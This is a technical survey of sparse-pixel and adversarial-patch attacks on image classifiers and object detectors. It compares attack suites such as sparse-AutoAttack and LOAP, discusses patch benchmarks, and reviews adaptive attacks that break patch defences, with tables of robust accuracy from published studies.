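Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, tried to reduce the attack iterations per training step from 20 to one. After ordinary training with one-step Sparse-PGD and a training limit of 20 pixels, the model classified 90.4% of images correctly under the one-step attack, more than the 77.5% on clean images, but 0.0% under sparse-AutoAttack.

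This is called catastrophic overfitting. Under L-infinity and L2 limits, it usually happens because the training perturbations are the wrong size, so researchers can often find adversarial examples by scaling the perturbation down. Here, scaling down the one-step perturbations never reduced accuracy below 69.1%. The one-step attack also chose almost entirely different pixels from sparse-AutoAttack, so Zhong and colleagues concluded that the main problem was the choice of pixels.

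Their remedy, Fast-LS-L0, combines one-step sTRADES with two techniques. It replaces the fixed labels with soft labels, which include a running average of the model's earlier predictions, and adds random noise to the training images. They also added both techniques to the 20-step version of sTRADES.

The table shows robust accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at 20 pixels and on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, at 12 pixels. The Sparse-PGD results are for its stronger version, and the Fast-LS-L0 results are for the variant that generates its training examples with cross-entropy.

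| Model and dataset | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20-step sTRADES | 81.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 20-step sTRADES with soft labels and noise | 72.2 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| CIFAR-10, one-step Fast-LS-L0 | 67.2 | 65.4 | 63.0 |
| GTSRB, 20-step sTRADES | 95.0 | 67.6 | 67.4 |
| GTSRB, 20-step sTRADES with soft labels and noise | 91.2 | 75.4 | 75.2 |
| GTSRB, one-step Fast-LS-L0 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 63.2 |

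The gap between gradient attacks and random search shrank from 19.9 points to 1.8 on CIFAR-10 and disappeared on GTSRB. The L0 constraint was equally non-convex in every row, so this is further evidence that training has a large effect on the gap. The number of attack iterations in training also seems to affect it. With soft labels and noise in both cases, the gap on GTSRB was 15.8 points after 20-step training and slightly reversed after one-step training. Overfitting to Sparse-PGD would produce this pattern, although Zhong and colleagues did not design the experiment to test that explanation.

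The ensemble matters most in the last row. Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS each left about 75% of the images correctly classified, but together they left only 63.2% because they fooled the model on different images. Combining them lowered robust accuracy by 11.2 points, or 56 of the 500 test images.

On CIFAR-10, the choice of attack also changes the ranking of the defences. The original sTRADES looks 14.5 points more robust than Fast-LS-L0 under Sparse-PGD alone, but 1.3 points less robust under the ensemble. Fast-LS-L0 took 50 minutes to train, compared with five and a half hours for sTRADES.

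### Larger images

Zhong and Liu also tested 500 images each from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and GTSRB. The limit on ImageNet-100 was 200 pixels. The GTSRB test used a limit of 600 pixels and images resized to 224 × 224, so its results are not comparable with the 12-pixel ones above. The figures are again robust accuracy in percent.

| Model | Sparse-RS | SAIF | Sparse-PGD, sparse gradient | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Ensemble |
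|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, undefended | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-100, PGD0-trained | 6.8 | 11.0 | 1.8 | 18.8 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet-100, sAT | 61.4 | 69.0 | 78.0 | 77.8 | 61.2 |
| GTSRB, undefended | 18.0 | 9.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| GTSRB, PGD0-trained | 37.6 | 13.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GTSRB, sAT | 88.4 | 96.2 | 88.6 | 96.2 | 85.4 |

Random search was much less reliable on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, where Sparse-RS had been the strongest member against the PGD0-trained models. Sparse-RS left 37.6% of the images correctly classified on the PGD0-trained GTSRB model, while both gradient attacks left 0.0%. Its 10,000 queries were probably too few to choose 600 pixels from 50,176.

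On the ImageNet-100 version of sAT, SAIF was nine points stronger than either version of Sparse-PGD, although it had been far weaker on most CIFAR-10 models. This result contradicts Zhong and Liu's claim that Sparse-PGD is always the best white-box attack. It also fits the idea that sAT has learned to resist Sparse-PGD in particular, since SAIF also uses gradients but updates the perturbation differently.

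### Running time and the reliability of the scores

On an Nvidia V100 graphics card, sparse-AutoAttack took 148 minutes to test 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on sTRADES. Its three members took 146 minutes in total when run separately. Skipping already broken images saved no time because the gradient attacks, which run first, broke few images on this model. At that rate, the full 10,000-image test set would take about 25 hours. The ensemble was still much faster than CornerSearch, which took 604 minutes, and PGD0 with restarts and targeted runs, which took 750.

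Sparse-RS was still improving at 10,000 queries, but Zhong and Liu stopped there because of the computation required. This matters most for sAT and sTRADES, where Sparse-RS found nearly all of the ensemble's successful attacks, so their true robust accuracy is probably lower than the published 36.2% and 61.7%. A stronger random search, such as BruSLeAttack, might also lower these figures.

The ensemble also fixes the initial exchange of Sparse-RS at the tuned value of 0.8, so an evaluator does not need to set any parameters. However, this value may not suit every dataset or pixel limit.

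Zhong and Liu also designed both the ensemble and the defences that score best under it. The sTRADES settings they published are those that gave the highest robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack in their experiments. Selecting a defence this way can favour models that resist these three attacks in particular. The 2025 results do not remove this concern, because they come from the same research group and use the same ensemble.

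Cinà and colleagues, a separate group, ran Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS individually but not as an ensemble, and their 18 models did not include sAT or sTRADES. Their longer runs partly match Zhong and Liu's results, with Sparse-RS ahead of Sparse-PGD on the L-infinity-trained models. They also cite their own benchmark of more than 100 gradient-based attacks on nine other robust models, where σ-zero alone nearly matched the combined result of all the attacks. Adding σ-zero to sparse-AutoAttack would therefore be a sensible check on sAT and sTRADES, especially because neither model was trained on examples generated by σ-zero.

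## How do attack suites search for adversarial patches?

A patch has far fewer possible positions than the same number of scattered pixels, so the main difficulty is choosing the patch's content. Gradient attacks are good at this and often beat random search on patches.

Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced patch attacks in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They pasted one patch onto many training images at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusted it by gradient descent to raise the average log-probability of a chosen class. The finished patch also works on images that weren't used to optimise it. In one test, a network classified a banana on a table correctly with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker of the patch beside the banana, the network classified the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence. According to *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on patch defences, another group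 developed LaVAN (localized and visible adversarial noise) at about the same time. LaVAN worked only on digital images, and both attacks needed access to the model's internals.

### Choices that make patch results hard to compare

A patch's size relative to the image matters. An 8 × 8 patch covers 6.25% of a CIFAR-10 image. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, a 50 × 50 patch covers 5.0%, but a 20 × 20 patch covers only 0.8%. Some tests also allow several patches at once.

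Location can matter even more. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, attacked CIFAR-10 and GTSRB models with 8 × 8 patches placed at a fixed position near the top-left corner, at random positions, or at positions the attack improved as it ran. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. An image counts as broken if any of 33 runs succeeded.

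| Patches used in training | CIFAR-10: fixed | Random | Optimised | GTSRB: fixed | Random | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 87.5 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| Fixed position | 36.6 | 17.9 | 14.9 | 97.0 | 14.4 | 6.1 |
| Random position | 49.0 | 39.1 | 36.7 | 96.6 | 88.7 | 83.6 |
| Optimised position | 72.1 | 60.4 | 54.9 | 96.7 | 92.6 | 89.4 |

The undefended GTSRB model looks quite robust when the patch stays in the corner, but the attack succeeds on almost every image once the patch can go elsewhere. Training on corner patches raises robust accuracy against them to 97.0%, but the model still has almost no robustness to patches in other places.

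An attack may also design a new patch for each image or use one universal patch for all images. On the CIFAR-10 model in the last row, image-specific patches reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 54.9%. A universal patch aimed at one class reduced it only to 90.9%, although the same kind of patch reduced the undefended model's accuracy to 25.2%. Someone who tested only universal patches could therefore wrongly conclude that training had made the model robust to patches.

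Printed patches must survive changes in lighting, distance and camera angle, so they usually need to be larger than digital ones. Brown and colleagues tried their printed patch on a third-party phone app and found that it worked only when it filled a large part of the picture. Some patches target object detectors, which locate and label the objects in a scene. An attack on a detector may aim to make an object disappear from the output, a failure with no direct equivalent in a classifier's robust accuracy.

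### LOAP: gradient steps with a moving patch

The LOAP (location-optimised adversarial patches) attack by Rao and colleagues creates a separate patch for each image and succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. It alternates between two kinds of update.

1. **Start.** The attack fills the patch with random values and places it at random.
2. **Update the content.** It computes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, moves every value in the patch by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clips the values to the pixel range.
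3. **Update the location.** It shifts the patch, with its content, a few pixels up, down, left and right, and computes the loss at each position. If any shift raises the loss, the patch moves in the best direction. Otherwise it stays where it is.
4. **Repeat.** After the last iteration, the attack returns the patch that gave the highest loss.

Testing all four directions takes four extra forward passes per iteration. A cheaper version tests only one random direction.

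Rao and colleagues kept the patch off the central 10 × 10 pixels so that it would not cover the object. That leaves 336 of the 625 possible positions for an 8 × 8 patch. Each shift moves the patch two pixels, so a single run can reach only about a quarter of these positions, those an even number of pixels from its starting point both horizontally and vertically. Random restarts help by giving the patch new starting positions and new initial content.

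Optimising the location made only a modest difference to the CIFAR-10 models in the table because, with 33 runs, random placement already tries many positions. In a smaller test with three restarts of 50 iterations, moving the patch reduced the robust accuracy of the model in the last row from 85.8% to 75.6%, about twice the reduction in the full test.

The number of iterations had a larger effect. On the CIFAR-10 model trained with random positions, three restarts with random placement left 83.6% of the images correctly classified after 10 iterations, 81.9% after 100 and 42.8% after 1,000. An evaluator who stopped at 100 iterations would have seen little progress and might have concluded that the attack had converged.

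Finding a position that works also gets harder as models become more robust. Rao and colleagues mapped the successful positions over 1,000 restarts. A patch fooled the undefended model at nearly every permitted position, but it fooled models trained on patches at only a few.

### Sparse-RS for patches and frames

Croce and colleagues adapted Sparse-RS to patches by changing either the patch's content or its location at each step. An untargeted attack makes four content updates and then one location update. A targeted attack updates the location once in ten steps, because its patches are larger and their content needs more updates.

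A location update shifts the patch by a random amount in each direction. On a 224 × 224 image, the first shifts can be up to 168 pixels, three quarters of the image's width, and this limit falls steadily to zero by the end of the run. The patch can therefore jump across the image early on, unlike in LOAP.

The patch starts as a black square covered with 1,000 smaller squares of random size, each in one of the eight corner colours. A content update paints another square in a random corner colour. For a 20 × 20 patch, the squares painted by updates start about 13 pixels wide and shrink to single pixels. In the second half of the single-pixel phase, the attack changes only one colour channel at a time.

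An adversarial frame has a fixed location, so Sparse-RS searches only for its content. A frame two pixels wide around a 224 × 224 image has 1,776 pixels, or 3.5% of the image. Square Attack fits this shape poorly because its squares must lie entirely inside the frame, which limits them to two pixels a side. Croce and colleagues instead draw larger squares that only partly overlap the frame and recolour the overlap, so one update can change a long strip.

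The 2022 tests used 500 ImageNet images and two undefended networks, with a limit of 10,000 queries for the black-box attacks. The table gives success rates in percent. The gradient attack is LOAP for patches and ordinary PGD on the border pixels for frames.

| Attack | 20 × 20 patch, VGG | ResNet | 2-pixel frame, VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack with estimated gradients (black-box) | 55.1 | 40.6 | 57.6 | 70.6 |
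| Sparse-RS with Square Attack's updates (black-box) | 85.6 | 78.5 | 77.8 | 80.7 |
| Sparse-RS with its own updates (black-box) | 87.8 | 79.5 | 90.2 | 94.0 |
| Gradient attack with true gradients (white-box) | 98.3 | 82.2 | 100 | 100 |

Square Attack's updates, designed for L-infinity, worked almost as well as the new updates on patches but clearly worse on frames. PatchAttack, an older black-box method that uses reinforcement learning and a fixed dictionary of patches, reached 46.1% on VGG and 49.0% on ResNet.

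The white-box attacks won every comparison on frames, although Sparse-RS had beaten them on scattered pixels in the same paper. This is probably because a frame fixes which pixels change, so the attack only has to choose their values between 0 and 1. That is the same as an L-infinity attack with the largest possible radius on a few pixels. PGD is strong in this setting and succeeded on every image.

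The gap was wider when the attacker wanted one particular wrong class. With 40 × 40 patches and 50,000 queries, Sparse-RS succeeded on 72.7% of images on VGG and 55.6% on ResNet, compared with 99.4% and 94.8% for white-box LOAP.

### Structured Sparse-PGD: a score for every position

LOAP tests only neighbouring patch positions, and Sparse-RS tests one new position at a time. Zhong and Liu extended Sparse-PGD so that a single backward pass estimates how useful each position would be.

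The structured version scores each position where the patch fits, rather than each pixel, and selects the highest-scoring positions. For an r × r patch on an h × w image, the positions form a grid of (h − r + 1) × (w − r + 1). A transposed convolution turns the selected positions into a pixel mask by adding a copy of the patch's shape at each one. Where copies overlap, the attack reduces the sum to 1.

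Take a 5 × 5 image and a 3 × 3 patch, which fits at nine positions. If the attacker may use two patches and selects the first and the fifth position, the calculation is:

```
positions      sum of stamps      pixel mask
1 0 0          1 1 1 0 0          1 1 1 0 0
0 1 0          1 2 2 1 0          1 1 1 1 0
0 0 0          1 2 2 1 0          1 1 1 1 0
               0 1 1 1 0          0 1 1 1 0
               0 0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0 0
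```

The two patches overlap in four pixels, so together they change 14 instead of 18.

To update the scores, the attack works backwards. It multiplies each pixel's gradient by the candidate change stored for that pixel, which estimates how much changing the pixel would raise the loss. An ordinary convolution then adds up these estimates over the nine pixels that a patch at each position would cover:

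```
pixel estimates      position estimates
0 0 0 0 0            2 6  8
0 1 0 2 1            2 7 10
0 0 1 2 2            1 4  7
0 0 0 1 1
0 0 0 0 0
```

The right-hand position in the middle row has the largest total, 10. If all the scores were equal before the update, this position would now have the highest score, and a single patch would move there directly. From the top-left position, LOAP would need several moves to get there, and each would have to raise the loss.

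These totals are linear estimates, so they can be wrong for a patch that changes the image strongly. They also depend on how good the stored changes are at positions the attack has not used yet. As with scattered pixels, only the unprojected version of Sparse-PGD improves the stored changes outside the current selection.

The same scheme covers other shapes. A row or column needs only one score, and a stamp can have the shape of a star, a heart or a letter. A one-pixel stamp gives the original attack on scattered pixels. For structured perturbations, however, Zhong and Liu made both step sizes 20 times smaller, and the attack draws new random scores after 50 iterations instead of three without a change of position.

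### What structured sparse-AutoAttack found

The structured ensemble uses the three attacks in sparse-AutoAttack, with Sparse-RS extended to arbitrary shapes. Zhong and Liu also ran LOAP for comparison, but it is not part of the ensemble. The table gives robust accuracy in percent on the CIFAR-10 test set and on 500 images from ImageNet-100. The "L0-trained" models were trained on scattered pixel changes, and the "patch-trained" models were trained on patches of the size used in the test.

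| Test and model | Clean | Sparse-RS | LOAP | Sparse-PGD, sparse gradient | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two 3 × 3 patches | | | | | | |
| Undefended | 93.9 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| L0-trained | 89.8 | 65.5 | 60.0 | 46.9 | 67.5 | 46.7 |
| Patch-trained | 87.9 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 72.8 | 81.7 | 72.3 |
| CIFAR-10, one 5 × 5 patch | | | | | | |
| Undefended | 93.9 | 7.5 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
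| L0-trained | 89.8 | 56.4 | 35.0 | 26.7 | 44.3 | 26.7 |
| Patch-trained | 89.5 | 72.9 | 73.1 | 56.0 | 73.3 | 55.9 |
| ImageNet-100, two 10 × 10 patches | | | | | | |
| Undefended | 83.0 | 13.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| L0-trained | 86.2 | 27.8 | 10.8 | 10.6 | 33.0 | 10.0 |
| Patch-trained | 81.6 | 64.0 | 62.8 | 35.8 | 73.2 | 35.8 |

On the model trained for one 5 × 5 patch, Sparse-RS left 72.9% of the images correctly classified and the ensemble left 55.9%. This reverses the result for scattered pixels, where Sparse-RS was clearly stronger than Sparse-PGD on the L0-trained CIFAR-10 models.

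However, two of the gradient-based attacks, LOAP and the unprojected version of Sparse-PGD, were no better than random search on this model. Almost all of the difference came from the sparse-gradient version of Sparse-PGD, which was the strongest member of the ensemble in every row. The full ensemble lowered that version's figures by at most 0.6 points, so on patches sparse-AutoAttack is only slightly stronger than that version alone.

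This may be partly because a patch has few possible positions, so refining its content helps more than trying new ones. The sparse-gradient version refines the content and can use intermediate colours that Sparse-RS never tries. The patch-trained models learned from Sparse-PGD examples but still failed most often against Sparse-PGD, so overfitting to the training attack, which probably affected the L0 results, did not protect them here.

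Changing a whole row of pixels gave a similar ranking. On the CIFAR-10 model trained for one row, the sparse-gradient version left 77.3% robust accuracy and Sparse-RS left 85.9%.

Zhong and Liu also tested faint shapes, which they call adversarial watermarks, by adding an L-infinity limit to the shape limit. On an undefended ImageNet-100 model, the ensemble left 44.2% robust accuracy with a circle 18 pixels across and changes of at most 8/255. Raising the limit to 64/255 reduced this to 8.8%. The best single attack left 47.2% at the smaller limit, so the attacks complemented each other a little more here.

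### The 14 × 14 patch on ImageNet-100

An attack outside the ensemble beat it in one published comparison. With a single 14 × 14 patch on the L0-trained ImageNet-100 model, LOAP reduced robust accuracy to 10.2%, compared with 14.6% for the full ensemble and 15.4% for its best member. If these figures are correct, the 4.4-point gap between LOAP and the full ensemble means that the ensemble missed adversarial examples for at least 22 of the 500 images.

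However, the results for this patch size contain errors. On 500 images, every robust accuracy must be a multiple of 0.2%, but the published figures include 7.5%, 2.3%, 1.7% and 28.3%. The figures for Sparse-RS, LOAP, the sparse-gradient version and the ensemble on the undefended model are also identical to the CIFAR-10 figures for the 5 × 5 patch, which suggests that someone copied them into the wrong table. The two figures in the comparison with LOAP are possible on 500 images, but they appear next to an impossible one. Until someone repeats the test, they are weak evidence that the ensemble needs LOAP, though adding it would still be a precaution that takes little extra work.

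### What the patch results imply about scattered pixels

The patch results are also a check on the L0 ensemble. Two 3 × 3 patches change at most 18 pixels, so an attacker who may change any 20 pixels could make the same changes. Robust accuracy against the 20-pixel attacker can therefore be no higher than against the two patches.

The published figures are inconsistent with this rule. The L0-trained CIFAR-10 model has 46.7% robust accuracy under two 3 × 3 patches. This model appears to be sTRADES, which has the same clean accuracy. Under the L0 ensemble, sTRADES has a reported robust accuracy of 61.7% at 20 pixels. If the two are the same model, the L0 figure is at least 15 points too high.

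The discrepancy is much larger on ImageNet-100. Two 10 × 10 patches, which change at most 200 pixels, left the L0-trained model with 10.0% robust accuracy. The L0 ensemble, limited to 200 scattered pixels, left what appears to be the same model, sAT, with 61.2%. Even random search lowered accuracy much further when it had to keep the pixels together, to 27.8% instead of 61.4%.

An unrestricted search could find these patches, but it is very unlikely to assemble 200 pixels into two solid blocks by chance. Limiting the attacker to blocks removes most of the search space but apparently keeps many of the effective changes. Evaluators who report L0 robustness should therefore also run patch attacks within the same pixel limit.

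### Is there a standard patch benchmark?

No patch suite has become a common standard the way AutoAttack has for L-infinity and L2. Structured sparse-AutoAttack has the most similar design, but its results come from its own designers. The best-known patch benchmarks use ready-made patches or measure something other than worst-case robust accuracy.

Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) published ten universal patches in *ImageNet-Patch*, each 50 × 50 pixels and aimed at a different class. They optimised the patches against three older networks together, with random shifts and rotations, so that the patches would also work on other models. An evaluator pastes them onto the 5,000 images that RobustBench uses, without further optimisation. Pintor and colleagues tested 127 models this way and proposed a leaderboard.

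They describe the result of testing with the ten fixed patches as approximate, and it can greatly overestimate a model's robustness. Adversarially trained models almost never predicted the patch's target class, but their accuracy fell about as much as that of ordinary models. Patches also transfer poorly between some networks. When Croce and colleagues used a white-box attack to make universal 50 × 50 patches for VGG, 99.6% of attempts on new images succeeded against VGG and 0.0% against ResNet. A model that resists the ten fixed patches may therefore fail against a patch made for it.

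*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) reuses the same ten patches to study position. It places each patch, in three sizes, at 12,544 points on every ImageNet validation image, which gives about 19 billion possible placements. This replaces a local position search with a nearly exhaustive one, but the patch content stays fixed.

Other benchmarks are designed for physical realism. In *REAP*, Hingun (2022) placed patches on more than 14,000 photographed traffic signs and adjusted them for each sign's angle and lighting. Success in simpler digital tests did not predict success under these conditions, and patches appeared less dangerous than earlier work had suggested. So low robust accuracy under a digital patch attack is a poor guide to how often a printed patch would work on the road.

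*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences using 13 attacks and 11 detectors, and presented this as the first benchmark of patch defences for object detectors. It released 94,000 images with 94 types of patches, which others can reuse as a fixed test. *AdvScene* (2026) still found that existing tests were poor at measuring how a patch performs in a real place. It reconstructs real scenes and reports the distances and angles from which a fixed patch succeeds, instead of a single robust accuracy.

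## Which sparse and patch defences fail once an attack is built for them?

Many patch defences leave the classifier unchanged and add another stage to the system. This stage may be a detector that rejects images that seem to contain a patch, a mask that covers the suspicious region before the image reaches the classifier, or a purifier that rebuilds the image to try to remove the attacker's changes. Testing with attacks that don't account for the added stage can produce high robust accuracy for a defence that a small change to the attack would break.

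### What a fixed suite leaves out

Suppose a detector rejects every image it scores above 0.5. Patch A gives a classifier margin of −5 and a detection score of 0.9. Patch B gives a margin of only −0.2 but a detection score of 0.3. Both patches cause an error, but only B gets past the detector. An attack that uses only the margin ranks A above B, or stops at the first error it finds, so it can miss B.

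Masks cause a different problem because they usually depend on a hard threshold. Once the mask covers the patch, small changes to the patch no longer affect the classifier's output, so the gradient is zero even when the evaluator attacks the complete system. Random search broke the ABS models without gradients, but random changes to a covered patch don't alter the scores while it stays covered, so the scores can't be used to identify which changes bring the patch closer to escaping the mask.

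### Building the defence into the attack

A defence-specific attack, which the literature calls an adaptive attack, includes the added stage in its search. Against a detector, the usual method is to minimise a sum:

L(x′) + λ · D(x′)

L is the ordinary attack loss, such as the margin, D is the detection score of the altered image x′, and λ sets the weight given to avoiding detection. With λ = 1, patch A scores −4.1 and patch B scores 0.1, so the attack still selects A because the lower score wins. With λ = 10, A scores 4.0 and B scores 2.8, so the attack selects B. If λ is too large, the attack produces a patch that goes undetected but doesn't fool the model, so an evaluator has to try several values.

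If a mask or purifier consists of smooth operations, the attacker can compute gradients through it directly. Otherwise, the attacker can use a straight-through estimate, which runs the real defence on the forward pass but treats its output as equal to its input when computing the gradient. This works well when the defence changes the image only slightly. When the defence blacks out the patch, the estimate shows how the covered pixels would affect the classifier if they were left uncovered, but not how to avoid the mask. The attack then needs a separate term for avoiding the mask, like the one used to evade a detector.

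Against a random defence, the attacker can average the gradient over n runs, which makes each step about n times as expensive.

### An L0 defence based on a sparse Fourier transform

Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, proposed a purifier to defend against L0 attacks. It relies on the fact that a few large Fourier coefficients describe most of a natural image, whereas a change to a few pixels spreads over all the coefficients.

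For example, a single coefficient describes a row of four grey pixels with the values (5, 5, 5, 5). If an attacker changes the third pixel to 9, keeping only the largest coefficient sets every pixel to the average, 6. A robust method instead searches for a constant row that differs from the input in at most one pixel, and so recovers the original row of 5s. Bafna and colleagues gave an algorithm that does this approximately for real images and proved a bound on its error when the attacker changes few enough pixels.

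In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke this defence and 12 others with attacks designed for each. The proof did not prevent this because it limits the error in the reconstructed image, and a classifier can still misclassify an image that is close to the original. Natural images also have many small coefficients, so the reconstruction is never exact and an attacker can exploit the remaining error.

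### Watermarking and local gradient smoothing

Digital watermarking, a 2018 defence by Hayes, treats a patch like a visible watermark. It locates the patch with a saliency map, which shows the pixels that most influence the classifier, and then fills in that region. Local gradient smoothing (LGS), from 2019, dampens the regions where neighbouring pixels differ most abruptly.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues showed in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) that simple white-box attacks break both digital watermarking and local gradient smoothing (LGS). Zheng and colleagues explain that an attack can get past LGS by adding a term to its loss that rewards smooth patches, which leaves the defence little to dampen.

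Later tests on object detectors show how much the choice of attack matters. They measure average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100% and is high when a detector finds most of the people in the images with few false alarms. The table compares two tests on Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. The fixed-attack figures are Zheng and colleagues' averages over several kinds of patch. The other figures come from *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026), in which Zhang, Chang and colleagues adapted one patch attack to each defence.

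| Defence | AP under fixed attacks | AP under a defence-specific attack | How the second attack handles the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 37.0 | – |
| LGS | 80.6 | 24.8 | gradient through the defence |
| NAPGuard | 85.8 | 47.0 | extra loss term |
| SAC | 65.8 | 57.7 | straight-through estimate |
| Jedi | 68.1 | 64.4 | straight-through estimate |

NAPGuard trains a second detector to find patches. SAC (segment and complete) trains a network to mark the patch's pixels, then completes the marked shape and removes the patch. Jedi finds regions of high entropy, where pixel values are unusually varied, and paints over them.

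LGS seems to add 34 points under the fixed attacks, but under the attack designed for LGS, the detector does worse with it than with no defence. The two tests used different patches, so only large differences between the columns are informative.

The last column may explain why SAC and Jedi appear to hold up. A straight-through estimate does not help a patch avoid the mask, so this attack was probably weak against both defences even though it was built for them. Zheng and colleagues also attacked SAC with knowledge of how it works and found it easy to bypass.

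### The 2025 detector benchmark

In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, the 11 detectors averaged an AP of 30.7% under fixed attacks without a defence. NutNet, which uses a generative model to find regions unlike ordinary images, raised this average to 76.5%, the best result of the nine defences without certificates. PAD reached 76.1% and SAC 60.9%. DIFFender came last with 56.2%. It locates and repairs patches with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step.

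The results changed under attacks built for each defence. SAC failed, NutNet was weakened more than DIFFender, and PAD was largely unaffected. Zheng and colleagues attribute DIFFender's resistance to the randomness of its diffusion model, which makes an attack hard to train. PAD uses a large segmentation model, Segment Anything, and looks for regions that don't fit the rest of the scene, which they argue makes its gradients hard to exploit.

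They give a different reason for Jedi and for Zmask, a defence that detects unusually strong activations inside the network. Both target properties that patches seem to need, so an attacker who suppresses those properties to evade the defence also weakens the patch.

Even a fixed patch can break a defence if it differs from the patches the defence was trained on. Zheng and colleagues tested SAC on AdvCloak, a patch meant to hide its wearer from detectors, and the average precision (AP) was 4.2%. After they retrained SAC on a wider collection of patches that did not include AdvCloak, the AP rose to 71.3%. Retraining Adyolo, which also learns to detect patches, raised its AP only from 18.3% to 22.4%. Both retrained defences were tested on ready-made patches, so the gains don't show that either would withstand an attack designed for it.

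### IAP: patches that do not look like patches

SAC also fails against an attack that was not built for it. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) proposed an invisible adversarial patch for image classifiers. The attack places the patch in a region that matters to the classifier and has enough texture to hide changes. It starts from the image's own pixels instead of random colours. Each update changes a pixel's three colour channels by the same amount, which is meant to preserve its basic colour. A penalty discourages changes where people would notice them.

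In one study, 28 participants identified the altered image in 4.2% of the pairs that used IAP. They identified it in 94.5% of the pairs that used ordinary PGD inside the patch, where PGD could change each entry by at most 16/255.

Dutta and Zhang designed 84 × 84 patches to make an undefended ResNet-50 predict "toaster", then passed the patched images through six defences. Each patch covers 14% of the image. The table shows the percentage of patched images still classified as "toaster" after each defence. Jujutsu and DiffPAD are two more defences that find and repair patches, and GDPA is an attack that blends a generated patch into the image.

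| Defence | Brown and colleagues' patch | LaVAN | GDPA | PGD inside the patch | IAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 2.7 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 11.6 | 100 |
| Jedi | 46.8 | 50.9 | 67.1 | 68.2 | 78.6 |
| Watermarking | 1.4 | 54.0 | 1.3 | 79.0 | 89.8 |
| Jujutsu | 0.0 | 0.3 | 94.0 | 95.1 | 99.8 |
| DIFFender | 35.5 | 53.2 | 57.0 | 95.7 | 99.8 |
| DiffPAD | 33.2 | 39.8 | 52.1 | 92.1 | 98.6 |

IAP reached 100% against SAC, while the other attacks reached at most 11.6%. SAC learned to recognise conspicuous patches, so it probably didn't detect IAP's patches and removed nothing. The patches were not optimised against any of the six defences, so the figures are lower bounds on what a defence-specific attack could achieve at this patch size.

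Ordinary PGD succeeded on more than 90% of the images against Jujutsu, DIFFender and DiffPAD once the size of its changes was limited, so much of the effect doesn't require IAP. A threat model that allows any pixel values within the patch also allows faint changes, so a patch suite should routinely include faint patches.

### Larger patches and adversarial clothes

A defence's weakness may also show only at some patch sizes. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested feature norm clipping (FNC), which caps the length of the feature vectors inside the network because patches tend to produce unusually long ones.

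At the usual patch size, FNC kept the AP above 53%, compared with 37.3% for the undefended detector. Zhang, Hu and colleagues then made the patch's sides up to 1.5 times as long but kept its resolution at 300 × 300, so the attack had the same number of values to adjust. Patches made on the undefended detector never brought the defended detector's AP below 60%. Patches made on the defended detector grew stronger with size, and at 1.5 times the usual length FNC no longer gave any clear benefit against them.

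A person can't easily carry such a large board, but clothes can cover a similar area. The team used a three-dimensional model of a person to optimise four patterns, each against different detectors. They had each pattern printed on fabric and made into a shirt and trousers, then filmed two people wearing the clothes. The table shows the percentage of video frames in which Faster R-CNN failed to find the person. The adversarially trained detector's training included L-infinity attacks but no patches or clothes.

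| Defence | Pattern made on the undefended detector | On the adversarially trained one | On the FNC one | On all three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 96.1 |
| SAC | 96.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 96.1 |
| LGS | 28.1 | 78.9 | 13.3 | 82.8 |
| FNC | 95.3 | 46.9 | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| Adversarial training | 5.5 | 76.6 | 7.8 | 64.8 |

Adversarial training fails in 76.6% of frames when the pattern on the clothes targets it, although it seems almost immune to a pattern optimised on the undefended detector. The pattern that targets adversarial training works less well on the FNC defence. Clothes with one pattern optimised on all three models together beat each of the nine defences in the study in at least 64.8% of frames.

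SAC's figures are identical to those with no defence in all four columns, which suggests that it did not treat the clothes as a patch. This is partly a change of threat model, since a defence for patches of limited size is not designed for clothes. The result still matters for surveillance cameras, because an attacker can choose what to wear.

### Two defences that report surviving

In *SpaNN*, Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) argue that many detectors are fragile because they use a single threshold, which an attacker can learn to stay below. SpaNN applies 20 thresholds to the activations of the network's first convolutional layer. For each threshold, it clusters the strong activations and records four measurements, such as the number of clusters. A small network then uses these 80 numbers to predict whether the image contains a patch. In a test with clean images and successful single-patch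 attacks on a person detector, SpaNN classified 90.2% of images correctly, compared with 65.9% for NAPGuard.

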